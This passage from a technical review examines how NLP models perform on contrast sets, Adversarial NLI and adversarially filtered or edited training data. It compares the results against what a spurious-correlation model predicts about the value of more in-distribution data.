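The edited items are not much harder for people. On four of the datasets, the researchers tested themselves on items their colleagues had edited, and their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points. The models' scores on the same four datasets fell by 4.6 to 15.2 points.

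Consistency is always lower than accuracy because it requires several right answers at once. On IMDb, a model with unrelated errors on original and edited reviews would get both right 79% of the time. The actual figure is 78%, so consistency adds little information beyond accuracy there. In the grammar task, unrelated errors would give about 30%, but the parser scored only 17%. It had to decide, for example, whether "with" belongs to "demanded" or "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders". If the ending becomes "with great urgency", the answer changes from "talks" to "demanded". A parser that decides only from the words "demanded talks with" gives the same answer both times, so it gets one sentence right and the other wrong.

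### Would more ordinary data help on edited items?

Edited items keep the topic and style of the training data, so more of that data could help a model on them. But an edit often changes the label while leaving a shortcut in place, so a model that relies on the shortcut gets the item wrong. The spurious-correlation account predicts that more training data will bring especially small gains, or even losses, on such items.

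In the earlier Gaussian model of core and spurious features, more data lowers accuracy under a reversed shortcut only if accuracy is already below 50%. Four of the datasets above (PERSPECTRUM, IMDb, BoolQ and NLVR2) have two possible answers, and the models scored between 61% and 86% on their edited items. If this rough model is a fair guide, more ordinary data should help on all four. The parser is more worrying because it chose mainly between two plausible attachments and scored 46%. More data might strengthen its reliance on three words.

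Accuracy could improve on both original and edited items while the gap between them stayed large. In the Gaussian example with the stronger core evidence, the gap between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy under a reversed shortcut is 16 points with 25 training examples and still 14 with unlimited data.

These are predictions from a toy model, and Gardner and colleagues did not vary the amount of training data. In discussing how to build better test sets, they argue that collecting more data cannot remove the biases of the original annotation process, because the new data will have similar ones. But a larger training set with the same biases may contain enough counterexamples for a model to learn when a shortcut fails.

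Sometimes the ordinary data contain hardly any such examples. Li, Shengshuo and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)*, used a computer grammar of English to edit natural language inference (NLI) pairs automatically. For example, "Alice is driving a car" contradicts "Alice is playing piano", but one rule changes the sentences to "Alice will be driving a car" and "Alice was playing piano" and labels the new pair neutral. RoBERTa-large, trained on the ordinary MNLI pairs, got 93% of the original pairs right and only 5% of the edited ones. It got 85% to 91% right when the edits rephrased both sentences without changing the label.

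Of the training sentences that the grammar could parse, 3% were in the future tense, and the researchers attribute the low score to a lack of pairs with mismatched tenses. More data from the same source won't help if the source doesn't produce such pairs. When the researchers added automatically edited pairs to the training data, accuracy on this test rose to 99%. But three experts who checked a sample agreed with only 76% of the labels on label-changing edits. For example, "Alice died" still contradicts "Alice will be eating". The model had probably learned the editing rule's convention, and some of its earlier "errors" may have been reasonable answers.

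*Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) used a language model to write the edits. An ELECTRA-small model trained on SNLI scored 89% on the ordinary test set and 85% on a new set of edited pairs. That drop is smaller than any of the ten that Gardner and colleagues found, though the tasks and models differ.

Training that helps models resist attacks that keep the label the same can also make them less accurate on contrast sets. *CLINE* (2021) tested BERT and RoBERTa after training them to give the same answer when the input changes slightly. Accuracy rose on texts in which a program had substituted words without changing the correct label, but it fell on contrast sets, possibly because the models had also learned to ignore small changes that alter the correct label.

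### Writing examples to fool a model

For Adversarial NLI, Nie and colleagues gave crowdworkers a passage and a target label, and asked for a hypothesis that would make a model choose a different label. One passage explains that melee weapons, unlike ranged weapons, are used in hand-to-hand combat. A worker wrote that melee weapons are good for both ranged and hand-to-hand combat, which contradicts the passage, but the model labeled it "entailment". Workers saw the model's answer after each attempt and had up to five attempts in the first round and ten in later rounds. The test set includes only hypotheses that fooled the model and whose labels other people confirmed.

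The researchers did this in three rounds. In the first, the workers faced a BERT model trained on SNLI and MNLI. In the second and third, they faced RoBERTa models also trained on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and the examples from earlier rounds. The third round added passages from news, fiction and court transcripts. The confirmed success rate was 18% of attempts in the first round, 8% in the second and 9% in the third.

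The table gives test scores, where chance is 33%. Bold marks the type of model the workers were trying to fool in that round.

| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: SNLI and MNLI | **0.0%** | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa: SNLI and MNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| RoBERTa: the above and FEVER | 54.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| RoBERTa: the above and round 1 | 68.7% | **19.3%** | 22.0% |
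| RoBERTa: the above and round 2 | 71.2% | 44.3% | **20.4%** |

The second column could mislead someone looking for the effect of more data, because workers wrote round 2 to fool the RoBERTa model trained with both FEVER and round 1. That model's score on round 2 is therefore low by construction. RoBERTa's score there fell from 25.4% to 19.3% as the two datasets were added, while the same additions raised its score by 21 points on round 1, which targeted BERT.

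### Why the target's score starts too low

BERT's zero on round 1 says little about its ability, because the test excludes everything it got right. RoBERTa learned from the same ordinary data and scored 48%. The effect also reaches models that resemble the target. Let s be the probability that a model gives the target's wrong answer, and t the probability that it picks the right one of the other two labels when it doesn't. Its score is then

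score = (1 − s) × t

A model that guesses at random has s = 1/3 and t = 1/2, and scores 33%. Another model might have learned enough to share many of the target's mistakes, with s = 0.6 and t = 0.6. It would score only 24%, although it may do much better than guessing on ordinary sentences. A still better model, with s = 0.4 and t = 0.7, would score 42%. Accuracy on the adversarial test can therefore fall and then rise as a model improves.

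Selecting examples that a model gets wrong can also create a false gain. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 sentence pairs wrong, 40 of them because of chance in that training run. Retraining it on the same data with a different random seed might fix those 40 and produce 40 new errors. Accuracy on all 1,000 pairs would stay at 90%, but accuracy on the original 100 errors would rise from zero to 40%. Someone who had added training data at the same time could wrongly credit the data. Nie and colleagues reduced this problem in the later rounds by choosing at random among several RoBERTa models on each attempt.

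The model that the workers targeted can remain at a disadvantage even after training on the adversarial examples. After training on all three rounds, RoBERTa, the target in round 3, scored 44% on that round and BERT scored 46%, although RoBERTa was about five points better on MNLI. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested a wider range of models trained only on SNLI and MNLI. On rounds 2 and 3, most models were near chance and the largest DeBERTa models did better, but RoBERTa-large, the target in both rounds, was well below chance.

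### Filtering out easy examples

Adversarial filtering starts from an existing dataset, so no one has to write new examples. Phang and colleagues used AFLite with 18 models as the adversary. For MNLI, they first fine-tuned the adversary on a tenth of the training data and used it to turn each sentence pair into a list of numbers. They then trained many simple classifiers on random parts of the training set. They removed any test pair that enough of these classifiers labelled correctly, and repeated the process on what remained.

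If the classifiers relied on word overlap, for example, they would quickly remove the pair "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge", because the shortcut gives the right label. They would probably keep the pair if the second sentence were "The judge paid the actor". However, the method would also keep any pair with a wrong or debatable label.

Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after it was filtered with the strongest adversary. The ranking of the models changed with the adversary, and nearly every model dropped several places when the same pretrained model was the adversary. Some of the weakest models scored slightly higher when the adversary was stronger, perhaps because they did not make the same mistakes.

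Stronger adversaries also left more pairs in the test set on which human annotators had disagreed. MNLI's official label needs the support of only three out of five annotators, so a randomly chosen annotator may agree with it only 60% of the time. More training data cannot resolve such disagreements, so a flat learning curve on a filtered test might reflect disputed labels as much as the model's reliance on shortcuts.

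### Which tests still separate models?

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) checked which robustness tests were still difficult for newer models. They selected 101 pairs of training and test sets used in recent papers and fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters. On 14 pairs with a natural shift, at least one model scored over 90% in distribution and lost at most 3 points out of distribution. They reasonably conclude that these pairs can no longer reveal much about robustness. Most pairs for fact-checking and paraphrase detection remained difficult, as did reading comprehension.

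The challenge-set results include only models that scored at least 85% on the ordinary test. For several challenge sets, the table gives the best score any of these models reached and how far that score fell below the same model's score on the ordinary test.

| Test | How people made it | Best score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb contrast set | Edited test items | 95.7% | 0.3 points |
| SNLI, edited version | Edited items | 82.9% | 9.2 points |
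| BoolQ contrast set | Edited test items | 79.3% | 9.9 points |
| Adversarial NLI, round 1 | Written to fool BERT | 66.0% | 26.1 points |
| Adversarial NLI, round 2 | Written to fool RoBERTa | 53.5% | 38.6 points |
| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | Written to fool RoBERTa | 49.6% | 42.5 points |

Models had nearly closed the gap between the original and edited film reviews, where BERT had lost 9.6 points in 2020. On BoolQ, the smallest drop had shrunk from 15.0 points to 9.9. These improvements came with newer and often larger models, not with more BoolQ questions or film reviews, so they don't measure the effect of more in-distribution data. They do show that general progress in models can improve results on the edited items. Some challenge sets remained harder, including PAWS, where the best model scored about 51%.

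Progress on round 3 of Adversarial NLI looks even larger, from RoBERTa's 22% in 2019 to almost 50%. Part of that rise may come from testing models that the workers who wrote the examples had not tried to fool. More recent models do considerably better on such tests. Stacey and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025 on six difficult NLI sets, including all three rounds of Adversarial NLI, and it averaged 77% before any fine-tuning.

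Gupta and colleagues also measured the contrast consistency of Flan-T5-11B with eight examples in the prompt. Its consistency was much higher than the 2020 results for ROPES, Quoref, MC-TACO and IMDb, but not for BoolQ or DROP. The model had already trained on all of these datasets. Asking it to write out its reasoning never raised its consistency, and the newer models Llama-2 and Tülu-2 were less consistent on average.

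### The nearest thing to learning curves

In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) plotted OOD performance against ID performance for language models of three sizes. They varied the number of training examples, but also model size, training length and the number of adjustable parameters. Four of their tests involve adversarial construction.

| Test | Ordinary training data | How people made the test | OOD performance as ID performance rises |
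|---|---|---|---|
| DynaSent | Amazon reviews | Selected difficult sentences, then wrote others to fool a model | Rises steadily |
| AdversarialQA | SQuAD | Wrote questions to fool a model | Rises slowly, then quickly |
| Adversarial NLI | MNLI | Wrote hypotheses to fool a model | Falls, then rises |
| AdvCivil | Civil Comments | Added typos and distracting sentences automatically | Falls |

Only DynaSent follows the usual straight line. For AdversarialQA, Yuan and colleagues suggest that models learn shortcuts first and a fuller understanding of the task later. Tu and colleagues' work on counterexamples makes this plausible, but plotting raw percentages can also produce a bend without any change in how models learn. Suppose the relation is a straight line with a slope of 1 on the probit scale, with 50% OOD accuracy at 90% ID accuracy. OOD accuracy then rises from 10% to 33% as ID accuracy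 goes from 50% to 80%, and from 33% to 64% as ID accuracy goes from 80% to 95%.

On Adversarial NLI, accuracy falls and then rises, but it stays between roughly 28% and 38%, which is around chance. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first get better at a "distractor task", such as detecting word overlap, and later learn to ignore it. The V shape could also come from selecting hypotheses that fooled BERT or RoBERTa, because a model trained on MNLI may first come to share those models' mistakes and then stop making them. Testing on all the hypotheses the workers wrote, including those that failed to fool the target model, could separate these explanations. If selection causes the dip, it should disappear on this full set.

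The steady fall in scores on AdvCivil, a test for toxic comments, may come from models growing more reluctant to call comments toxic. The fall looks like the clearest support for the claim that ID progress can hurt, and Yuan and colleagues attribute it to growing reliance on shortcuts that the attacks remove. But their results for other models suggest the simpler explanation. Without fine-tuning, T0-3B scored 11% on Civil Comments and 81% on AdvCivil, while LLaMA-7B with examples in its prompt scored 90% and 20%. With only two labels, this pattern would arise if most Civil Comments test items were harmless, most AdvCivil items were toxic, and T0-3B called almost everything toxic while LLaMA-7B called almost nothing toxic. A model that became more reluctant to call comments toxic would then gain on Civil Comments and lose on AdvCivil, even if it used no shortcut.

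Nie and colleagues made a more direct comparison of training RoBERTa on a smaller sample of SNLI and MNLI with training it on all 943,000 pairs. On the Adversarial NLI development sets, the full data raised its score by 2.9 points on round 1 and 4.0 on round 3, but lowered it by 1.3 on round 2. The average gain was 2 points, compared with about a point or less on SNLI and MNLI themselves. This is slight evidence that more ordinary data helps, and it doesn't support the claim that such data does harm.

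Even that gain may be noise. The model trained on the full data scored 31% on the round 3 development set, but a RoBERTa model with the same kind of training data scored 22% on that round's separate test set. This 9-point difference is larger than any apparent effect of data size. The workers were also targeting RoBERTa in rounds 2 and 3, so a model from another family would be a better test.

Two experiments on newer models avoid that problem. Boglioni and colleagues found that extra SNLI examples raised the largest OLMo2 model's score on Adversarial NLI while the model was still learning the task. When Stacey and colleagues increased the number of SNLI examples from 5,000 to 20,000, GPT-4o-mini's average score on the harder sets barely changed. Liu and colleagues varied training-set size more systematically across 14 datasets, but their NLI tests included neither contrast sets nor Adversarial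 NLI.

### Do shortcuts explain the small gains?

Under the spurious-correlation account, ordinary data should help least on tests that weaken the shortcuts in those data. Adversarial NLI weakens one of them. When Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on SNLI and MNLI hypotheses without their premises, it scored 72% on SNLI and 62% on MNLI. On the three adversarial rounds it scored between 29% and 33%, about the same as guessing. The clues in the hypotheses had mostly stopped predicting the label but had not strongly reversed. In the Gaussian model, more data still helps after a shortcut vanishes, though less than in distribution.

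The small and uncertain gains on Adversarial NLI fit this prediction, but they could have other causes. A linguist who examined 500 development examples from each round found that 58% required reasoning from facts or outside knowledge, such as knowing that Rwanda has no coast, and 27% involved numbers, dates or ages. SNLI's image captions contain little of either, so a model could fail on these examples without using a shortcut.

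Contrast sets fit the prediction less well. If an edit keeps the shortcut but changes the label, the shortcut now leads to the wrong answer, which should hurt a model more than removing the shortcut. Yet the best models that Gupta and colleagues tested lost at most about 10 points on the edited sets in the table, compared with 26 to 43 points on Adversarial NLI. The edited sets have familiar topics and easier questions, and they weren't written to fool a particular model. These differences seem to matter more here than whether a shortcut is removed or reversed.

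The training data may also contain useful information that a model doesn't learn through ordinary training. Korakakis and Vlachos (2023), in *Improving the robustness of NLI models with minimax training*, trained BERT on FEVER and tested it on a challenge set where a model can't judge a claim without reading the evidence. Giving more weight to training examples with high loss raised accuracy on this set from 55.1% to 62.5% without adding any data.

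## At equal size, do edited or adversarially collected examples help more?

If shortcuts cause much of the drop in performance under shift, an example that breaks a shortcut should help more than an ordinary one. This mostly holds in experiments that fix training set size, provided the test targets the same shortcut or was made the same way as the new examples. On other shifted tests, the results range from clear gains to clear losses, so breaking a shortcut doesn't make a model robust in general.

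### Editing examples to change their labels

A larger ordinary sample contains counterexamples only at their natural rate, but people can also write them deliberately. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowdworkers to rewrite film reviews to express the opposite opinion, without making unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Such edits usually leave words unrelated to the opinion in place. For example, "horror" is associated with negative reviews in the original data, but once every review is paired with its edited version, the word appears about equally often with both labels.

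The table compares two BERT models trained on the same number of reviews.

| Test | 3,400 ordinary reviews | 1,700 ordinary reviews and their edited versions |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (ID) | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Edited film reviews | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter posts | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% |

On the last three tests, which contain no edited text, the half-edited training set did better in 14 of 15 comparisons across five kinds of model. This is good evidence that edits can help under a natural shift.

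The experiment also included larger sets of ordinary training reviews, which give a rough learning curve for the edited test. BERT's accuracy on edited reviews rose from 82% with 1,700 ordinary reviews to 88% with 19,000. Naive Bayes, a much simpler classifier based on word counts, got worse on edited reviews, falling from 48% with 3,400 ordinary reviews to 43% with 19,000, although its ID accuracy rose. Its accuracy on edited reviews was already below 50%, where more data can do harm in the Gaussian model of core and spurious features. The test had only 488 reviews, though, so chance may explain part of the fall.

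For NLI, the workers edited either the premise or the hypothesis of SNLI pairs.

| BERT's training data | SNLI (ID) | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 ordinary pairs | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 8,300 ordinary pairs | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300 pairs, mostly edited | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 ordinary pairs | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

When tested on edited premises, models trained on 8,300 pairs, most of them edited, did better than models trained on 500,000 ordinary pairs. Some of that advantage may come from learning the editors' habits, since the training and test edits came from the same project.

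A second network saw only the hypotheses, so it could learn nothing except shortcuts. Going from 8,300 to 500,000 ordinary pairs raised its accuracy on SNLI from 60% to 69% and lowered its accuracy on edited premises from 20.5% to 15.4%. A simple calculation explains the fall. Each hypothesis keeps its wording while the edited premises give it the two other labels, so the network can get an edited pair right only if it was wrong about the original. If its accuracy on the originals is p, its accuracy on the edited pairs should be about

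(1 − p) / 2

or 19.9% and 15.5% for the two training sets. More ordinary data therefore did strengthen the shortcut. But the same increase raised the accuracy of BERT, which saw both sentences, by about 10 points on edited premises. What BERT learned about the relation between the sentences more than made up for the stronger shortcut.

### Why the benefit of edits often fails to transfer

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested whether training on the same NLI edits helps on other kinds of text. They trained RoBERTa on a combined set of 8,300 edited and original pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, or on only the 1,700 originals that the workers had edited. On MNLI, training on the combined set worked better than training on the 1,700 originals but no better than training on the 8,300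 ordinary pairs.

Most diagnostic sets gave similar results. The exception was a set with "and false is not true" appended to every hypothesis, which leaves the correct label unchanged. On that set, training on the edited data gave worse results than training on even the 1,700 originals.

Lack of variety may explain why the edits did not help more. The edited set had 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

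Joshi and He offer a more precise explanation. Suppose a premise describes two children eating pizza, and an editor changes "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something". The verb alone changes the label. A model trained on many such pairs can learn to rely only on verbs, and then miss a change from "two children" to "three children".

Their analysis extends the Gaussian model. An ideal edit reverses the label and the core features but leaves the spurious features unchanged. In the combined data, the spurious features are then uncorrelated with the label, so regression gives them no weight. But if the edits change only some of the core features and leave the rest unchanged, regression gives the rest no weight either, for the same reason.

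One can work out when such partial edits are worthwhile. Let *a* and *b* again be the core and spurious evidence, and let *f* be the fraction of the core evidence that the edits change. With unlimited edited data, accuracy is Φ(√(fa)), whatever happens to the shortcut. With unlimited ordinary data, accuracy is Φ(a/√(a+b)) if the shortcut stops predicting the label. Edited data is therefore better only if

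f > a / (a + b)

To match ordinary data, the edits must cover at least three-quarters of the core evidence if it is three times as strong as the shortcut, but only a quarter if the shortcut is three times as strong. With a = 3 and b = 1, accuracy is 93% with ordinary data, 84% with edits that cover a third of the core evidence, and 96% with complete edits. Joshi and He use a stricter measure, the squared difference between a model's output and the ideal model's. They prove that when core and spurious evidence are equally strong, edited data does worse by this measure if the edits cover less than about 77% of the core evidence.

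They then tested the idea on SNLI with RoBERTa. Each training set had 1,400 pairs, and half the pairs in each edited set were edits of a single type.

| Training data | Test: word swaps | Test: insertions | Test: quantifiers | Test: negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Half word swaps | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Half insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |

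Training on each type of edit helped on tests of the same type and hurt on the other types shown. The pattern was weaker for the yes/no questions in BoolQ, where replacing 683 of 9,427 training examples with word-swap edits raised accuracy on all five types of edit tested. The many unedited examples left in the training set may have kept the model from ignoring other core features.

Mixing more types of edit into the same 1,400 SNLI pairs improved accuracy on MNLI. But edited data beat ordinary data on MNLI only below about 2,000 examples, probably because new ordinary examples kept adding variety while new edits repeated old patterns. The benefit also depended on pretraining. BERT reached 60.2% on MNLI with edited data and 59.7% with ordinary data, while RoBERTa reached 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary data.

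Edits can strengthen a shortcut. In SNLI, words like "no" and "not" tend to appear in contradiction examples, and this correlation was stronger in the edited data than in the originals. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation but no contradiction, training on edited data lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 55.7%. This result is consistent with the spurious-correlation account, because the edits had strengthened the shortcut that the test targets.

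### Writing questions to fool a model

Researchers can also collect training data adversarially, as they did for Adversarial NLI. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) compared this method with ordinary collection in a randomized experiment. Workers wrote five questions about each short Wikipedia passage they saw. One group earned a bonus for each question that fooled BERT, a second earned a bonus for each question that fooled another model, ELECTRA, and a third saw no model.

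For the comparison with BERT, the researchers built three training sets of 11,300 questions each, matched for the number of questions per passage. The table gives RoBERTa's average percentage of exactly correct answers after training on each set. It lists DROP, a test of counting and arithmetic, separately because DROP was also collected adversarially.

| Training questions | Three adversarial tests | DROP | 11 other datasets |
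|---|---|---|---|
| Written with no model | 24.3 | 24.4 | 45.7 |
| Written to fool BERT, chosen at random | 33.5 | 38.1 | 43.0 |
| Written to fool BERT, and succeeded | 32.8 | 34.1 | 38.3 |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on adversarial tests but worsened them on other tests, and the questions that had fooled BERT did the most harm. Workers seem to have avoided the kinds of questions BERT answered well. Only 4% of the questions that fooled it began with "when", compared with 13% of the ordinary ones. Like the single-type edits, these questions covered part of the task well and neglected the rest. Wrong answer keys may also have contributed, since a question with a wrong key can appear to have fooled BERT, and other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions.

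Kaushik and colleagues also directly tested the effect of adding in-distribution data by training RoBERTa on either 11,300 or 23,100 examples from Natural Questions, an existing collection. The larger set gave higher scores on all three adversarial tests and all 12 other datasets, including Natural Questions itself. The average gain was about 2 points. Results for BERT and ELECTRA were more mixed.

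### Twenty rounds on ten passages

A single round of adversarial collection may do little because workers can keep exploiting the same weaknesses. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds of NLI collection and updated the model after each, so that workers had to find new weaknesses. To keep this affordable, they used only ten passages as premises. In each round, workers wrote 550 hypotheses against the updated model, 550 against a fixed model, and 550 with no model. Each method produced 11,000 hypotheses, of which other workers confirmed about 7,000.

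The test consisted of about 1,000 hypotheses that NLP researchers wrote about the same passages without trying to fool a model. Ordinary data gave the highest accuracy for the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the updated adversary had an error rate of 15.6%. This was 26% lower than the rate for the model trained on ordinary data, which works out to about 21%. The human error rate was 6.8%.

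Adversarial examples therefore had an advantage only in large training sets, unlike edits, which had one only in small sets. Variety could explain both results. At equal size, the data from the updated adversary contained 25,600 distinct word pairs, compared with 23,300 in the ordinary data, while the edited SNLI data was less varied than ordinary SNLI.

The improvement did not extend to other premises. On HANS and on MNLI pairs from unfamiliar sources, all three final models scored about the same as the model they started from. Each adversarial example also cost about twice as much as an ordinary one.

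### Examples written by language models

Language models have since made edited examples much faster to produce. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* used Gemini 1.5 Pro to write 3,000 edits in 90 minutes. Adding them to SNLI's 550,000 training pairs raised a small ELECTRA model's accuracy on newly generated edits from 85.0% to 87.9%. Quantity alone can hardly explain the gain, since the training set grew by only about 0.5%. But the training edits came from items in SNLI's test set, and the edits used to measure accuracy may have reused some of the same sentences.

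Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, aimed the edits at known shortcuts. For example, every SNLI hypothesis containing "nobody is" contradicts its premise. A small OpenAI model, gpt-5-mini, kept such hypotheses and rewrote the premises to change the labels. Román Jaimes then further trained an ELECTRA model on 14,631 rewritten pairs and their originals. On test pairs made the same way, the share for which the model labeled both the original and rewritten versions correctly rose from 63.5% to 81.0%.

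The model's accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell from 89.4% to 84.1%, but only to 88.4% when the training data also included an equal number of ordinary pairs. Román Jaimes attributes the larger drop to forgetting. But the rewriting also made neutral pairs half as common as in SNLI, so the model may instead have learned to choose that label less often. The experiment is strong evidence that breaking a shortcut helps on tests of that shortcut, but it includes no tests from outside SNLI.

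Gains were broader from examples that weren't designed to counter a specific shortcut. In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) identified MNLI pairs on which RoBERTa's predictions had varied during training, and used GPT-3 to write new pairs with similar patterns of reasoning. People then labelled the new pairs. The table compares RoBERTa models trained on different mixtures.

| Training data | Pairs | HANS | Adversarial NLI | NLI Diagnostics |
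|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 393,000 | 78.1% | 32.4% | 68.5% |
| MNLI, part replaced by WANLI | 393,000 | 83.1% | 36.5% | 71.0% |
| MNLI plus WANLI | 496,000 | 82.0% | 36.8% | 71.6% |
| WANLI alone | 103,000 | 89.3% | 41.1% | 72.7% |

Models trained on WANLI alone were more accurate than models trained on MNLI, which is nearly four times larger, on all eight out-of-distribution tests. At equal size, replacing part of MNLI with WANLI raised accuracy on HANS by 5 points, while replacing part of it with Adversarial NLI's training data raised accuracy by less than 2. RoBERTa helped choose WANLI's training examples and was also the model that annotators tried to fool in two of Adversarial NLI's three rounds, which may partly explain WANLI's advantage on that test. The researchers didn't test which step of their method mattered most because collecting the data was too expensive.

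### Removing easy examples

Filtering out easy examples raises the share of difficult ones without anyone writing more. In *Generalized but not Robust?*, Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) removed the easiest 90% of three training sets with versions of AFLite, the adversarial filter that Phang and colleagues applied to test sets. They compared this with keeping all the data and adding other datasets for the same task. The table gives average OOD scores.

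| Task | Full training set | Hardest tenth | Full set plus other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI (SNLI) | 61.7% | 65.8% | 63.3% |
| Question answering (Natural Questions) | 32.9% | 21.4% | 42.7% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 46.0% | 33.7% | 47.4% |

Filtering helped only in NLI, and that gain came entirely from HANS. Average accuracy across the three parts of HANS rose from 46% to 60%. The average on the seven other NLI tests stayed at 68.4%, and accuracy on SNLI fell from 90% to 63%. These results are consistent with the filter weakening the word-overlap shortcut and doing little else for robustness.

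On the other two tasks, the filtered sets were also ten times smaller, so the losses there don't show that difficult examples are worse than ordinary ones. Gokhale and colleagues compared sets of equal size only for digits. Networks trained on random samples had higher OOD accuracy than networks trained on filtered samples of the same size, and accuracy rose as the samples grew. MNIST has no well-known shortcut comparable to word overlap, so the filter may have removed mostly typical, useful digits.
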